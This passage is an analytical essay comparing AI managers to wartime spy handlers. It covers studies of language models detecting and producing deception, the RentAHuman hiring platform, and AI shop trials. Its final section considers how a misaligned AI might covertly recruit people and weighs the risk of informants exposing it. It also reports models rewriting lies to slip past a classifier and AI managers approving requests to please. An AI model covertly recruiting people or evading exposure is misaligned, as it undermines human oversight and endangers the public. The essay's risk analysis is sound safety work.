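Laboratory studies suggest that language models, like people, tend to believe what they are told. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) tested four models, including GPT-4o-mini, on written statements. When simply asked whether a statement was deceptive, the models leaned towards calling it truthful. On most of the sets of statements, they did worse than simpler programs trained for the task. The researchers suggest that the models judge whether a statement is factually plausible and pay too little attention to the writer's possible motives. Such a model might have believed Curveball, whose fabricated story was plausible.

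Asking the models to reason step by step made some of the smaller ones suspicious instead, and they labelled more statements as lies. In larger models the bias towards truth returned whatever the wording of the prompt, and accuracy hardly improved. An owner may therefore be able to make a small model more suspicious by changing its instructions, but this does not make it better at telling true from false. Bond and DePaulo's review found the same of human judges with a suspicious temperament. The models tested here were modest even by the standards of 2025, and they saw only isolated statements. A current model with months of an operative's reports would have more evidence to judge from.

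The operative can use a language model too. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), people and a language model rewrote false statements to get them past an automated lie classifier. The model succeeded with 90.6% of the lies, compared with 52.7% for the people. On its first attempt, the model got 53.8% through. When it was only asked to paraphrase the lies, 35.4% got through, so the instruction to deceive helped.

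The target was a classifier, not an AI manager, but the result is relevant to any check that looks only at wording. If honest statements pass at the same rate, about nine times in ten, passing is no evidence of honesty. A human handler could notice when a terse agent became fluent, as X-2 feared the Abwehr would with Frutos. But that sign loses most of its value once honest workers also use AI to tidy up their messages.

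### Strangers for hire

RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI systems hire people for physical tasks. heise online's *Rent a human* explains that a worker is supposed to be paid once the AI accepts proof of the work, such as photographs. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* says that a photograph or location data can trigger the payment automatically. In theory, this is an almost ideal market for fabricators, because the customer never sees the work and pays on the evidence of a file.

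There is little evidence yet of how often workers cheat. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examines the 303 tasks publicly visible on 20 February. It documents fraud by people posting tasks, such as requests to open accounts under false pretences, but does not measure fraud by workers. One of the researchers tested the system as a worker by following an Instagram page, as a task required, and sending in a screenshot, but nobody accepted the application or paid for the work.

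Few workers had a chance to cheat because few were given any work. The 303 tasks had places for 12,049 people, and the paper's figures for the share of places filled range from 0.8% to about 2.4%. The platform claimed more than 776,000 sign-ups, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). Artificial Studio (2026), a blog relaying an investigation by the German newspaper *Die Zeit*, reports that a journalist contacted hundreds of users and found none who had received a job.

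It is also unclear how many of the employers were AIs. Software channels accounted for 99 of the 303 tasks (32.7%), but people can post through them too. One account posted 20 tasks, typically 28 seconds apart, which suggests automation but doesn't prove that an AI decided what to ask for.

One automated system was vulnerable to fabrication. It posted seven tasks asking people to telephone an organisation and send the answers to an address where software collected them, apparently with no human review. A worker could have invented the call. Nobody has shown that one did, but the system's owner might not have known if one had.

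There is better evidence that the person doing remote work may not be the person who registered. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* investigated a black market in accounts for Outlier, a platform that pays people to train AI. Its reporters posed as a Spaniard willing to lend his identity. The dealer they met said he prepared ten false accounts a day, and the chat group where he had found the reporters had about 1,000 members. Outlier required a telephone number and photo identification, which a real person can supply before somebody else takes over the work. Goetz's signallers similarly took over Norman's radio, although he had not sold it to them.

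Forged photographs make this worse. Suppose a fifth of workers are cheats, and 95% of the honest ones send a convincing photograph. If only 10% of the cheats can produce one, a convincing photograph lowers the chance that a worker is cheating from 20% to about 3%. If image generators let 80% of cheats produce one, it lowers the chance only to about 17%. Forgery also hurts honest workers, because an employer who distrusts photographs must ask for proof that is harder to provide, and some honest workers won't be able to provide it. A digital signature can show that nobody has altered the file since the camera made it, but not that the scene was genuine.

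### Where an AI differs from a human handler

An AI's clearest advantage should be in comparing reports. A model could review all of an operator's messages together in minutes, which SOE's staff never did, and repeat the review after every new message. It could also look for phrases and mistakes shared by supposedly separate sources. Luna's record shows why this may not happen. A simple attendance program would have caught the late arrivals, but Luna did not look until someone told it to. Anthropic notes that a shop's full history would be more text than its model could handle at once, so Claudius relied on notes. An AI handler that did the same would miss whatever it had left out of them.

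An AI has no promotion to lose by admitting that its best source is a fraud, but its training can have a similar effect if it rewards answers that please people or results that look like success. Claudius handed out discounts even though it had nothing to gain from them. According to TechFeed, Luna and a second AI, Mona, which runs a café in Stockholm, approved all 26 leave requests they received and gave no warnings for 27 unexcused late arrivals. Petersson told *Time* that developers increasingly train models to be more ruthless, which might make them less lenient. That would not necessarily make them more perceptive, and a model whose training rewards good figures may become less willing to question a worker who reports them.

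Physical observation is harder for an AI to replace. A human handler who doubts an agent can sometimes meet him, search him or follow him home. Cameras gave Luna some ability to observe people inside one shop, but outside it an AI must send a person to look and rely on that person's report, as Skorzeny did with the teams he sent to find Scherhorn.

Perhaps the largest difference is that a company can run thousands of copies of one model. The copies can check each other's judgments, but if they all make the same mistake, their agreement is no better as evidence than agreement among the Abwehr's agents in Britain. Anthropic tried this kind of check when it appointed an AI chief executive to supervise Claudius. The supervisor cut discounts by about 80%, but it approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Anthropic noted that the two shared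 many blind spots because they ran on the same underlying model.

GPT-5.6 Terra's lone dissent over the dismissal suggests that using models from different companies might help. But all seven models at first favoured the doubtful applicant on every run. That might have been a fair judgement on the facts they had then. The 17 runs that still favoured hiring after nobody could reach a referee are harder to excuse, and they suggest that models from different developers can share a weakness too.

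People can openly inspect a lawful AI manager's work, a protection that most of the deceived handlers lacked. Its employer can visit the shop, ring a supplier or read the records. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs Luna's staff and guarantees their pay, so nobody's livelihood depends on the AI alone. These arrangements protect the workers from the AI, and they also allow someone to notice when a worker is deceiving it. A company that saves money by removing the people who can check will have roughly the Abwehr's system, in which reports reached headquarters through whoever was running the source.

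### Would informants stop a misaligned AI?

A misaligned AI that recruited people would face the same deceptions with fewer remedies. It could not take a cheating recruit to court, or ask its owner to check the recruit's work, without risking exposure. Some recruits would invent results because that is easier than doing the task. Others might go to the police, who could then direct their replies or write them, as Giskes did with Lauwers's radio. The AI would have to judge from text and pictures whether it was still dealing with the same person and whose side that person was on.

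The risk of betrayal grows with the number of recruits. If each has an independent 5% chance of going to the authorities, the chance that at least one of 20 will do so is about 64%. One informant could do more damage than he would to a human network, because false information that one copy of the AI accepts might spread to all the others. The trials give some support to this view, since Claudius accepted an invented vote count and Luna was ready to hire someone whose history it could not confirm.

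There are several reasons not to rely on it. The trials tested commercial models at shopkeeping, with testers who could try repeatedly at no risk. They didn't test whether a model looking for informants could find them. Newer models may also become much better at comparing reports and remembering earlier ones, and more cameras and other sensors would let an AI observe directly some of what it must now take on trust.

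An AI might also tolerate losses that a human service could not. SOE needed each of its Dutch operators to be genuine, whereas an AI with many recruits and no concern for them might accept that most would fail it. That would help against recruits who merely cheat, since a few honest ones might be enough. It would help much less against informants, because more recruits mean more people who could inform on the AI, and it would not know which of them had.

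However, someone who believes he is doing an ordinary errand for an ordinary customer has no reason to call the police, so the 5% in the example could be close to zero for tasks that look innocent. The Englandspiel lasted two years, but a plan that needed people only once, for a short job, might be over before the authorities could deceive the AI. They would need at least weeks to learn of the AI, win over a recruit and gain the AI's trust. If the AI could do most of what it wanted through computers, deceiving it through its recruits would affect only the part that needed people.

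An AI that acted on false reports could still do damage, including damage that neither it nor the people deceiving it had planned. London kept sending real men and weapons because it believed in an imaginary Dutch army, and the United States used Curveball's inventions in its case for war. The authorities would have to treat a captured channel mainly as a way to find and stop the AI, and be very careful about what they told it.

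Informants would probably make it harder for a misaligned AI to run a long operation that depended on many people who understood what they were doing. They are a poor safeguard against anything quicker or better disguised, and no substitute for controls on the AI itself. Platforms could easily strengthen this limit by telling workers when software has posted a task, as Mehta and Deshkumar recommend. In February 2026 RentAHuman labelled the poster as "human" on 300 of the 303 tasks, including those that had come in through the software channels. Mehta and Deshkumar also found that seven simple screening rules flagged 52 of the 303 tasks, only one of them wrongly, but they tested the rules on tasks they had already studied, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones.
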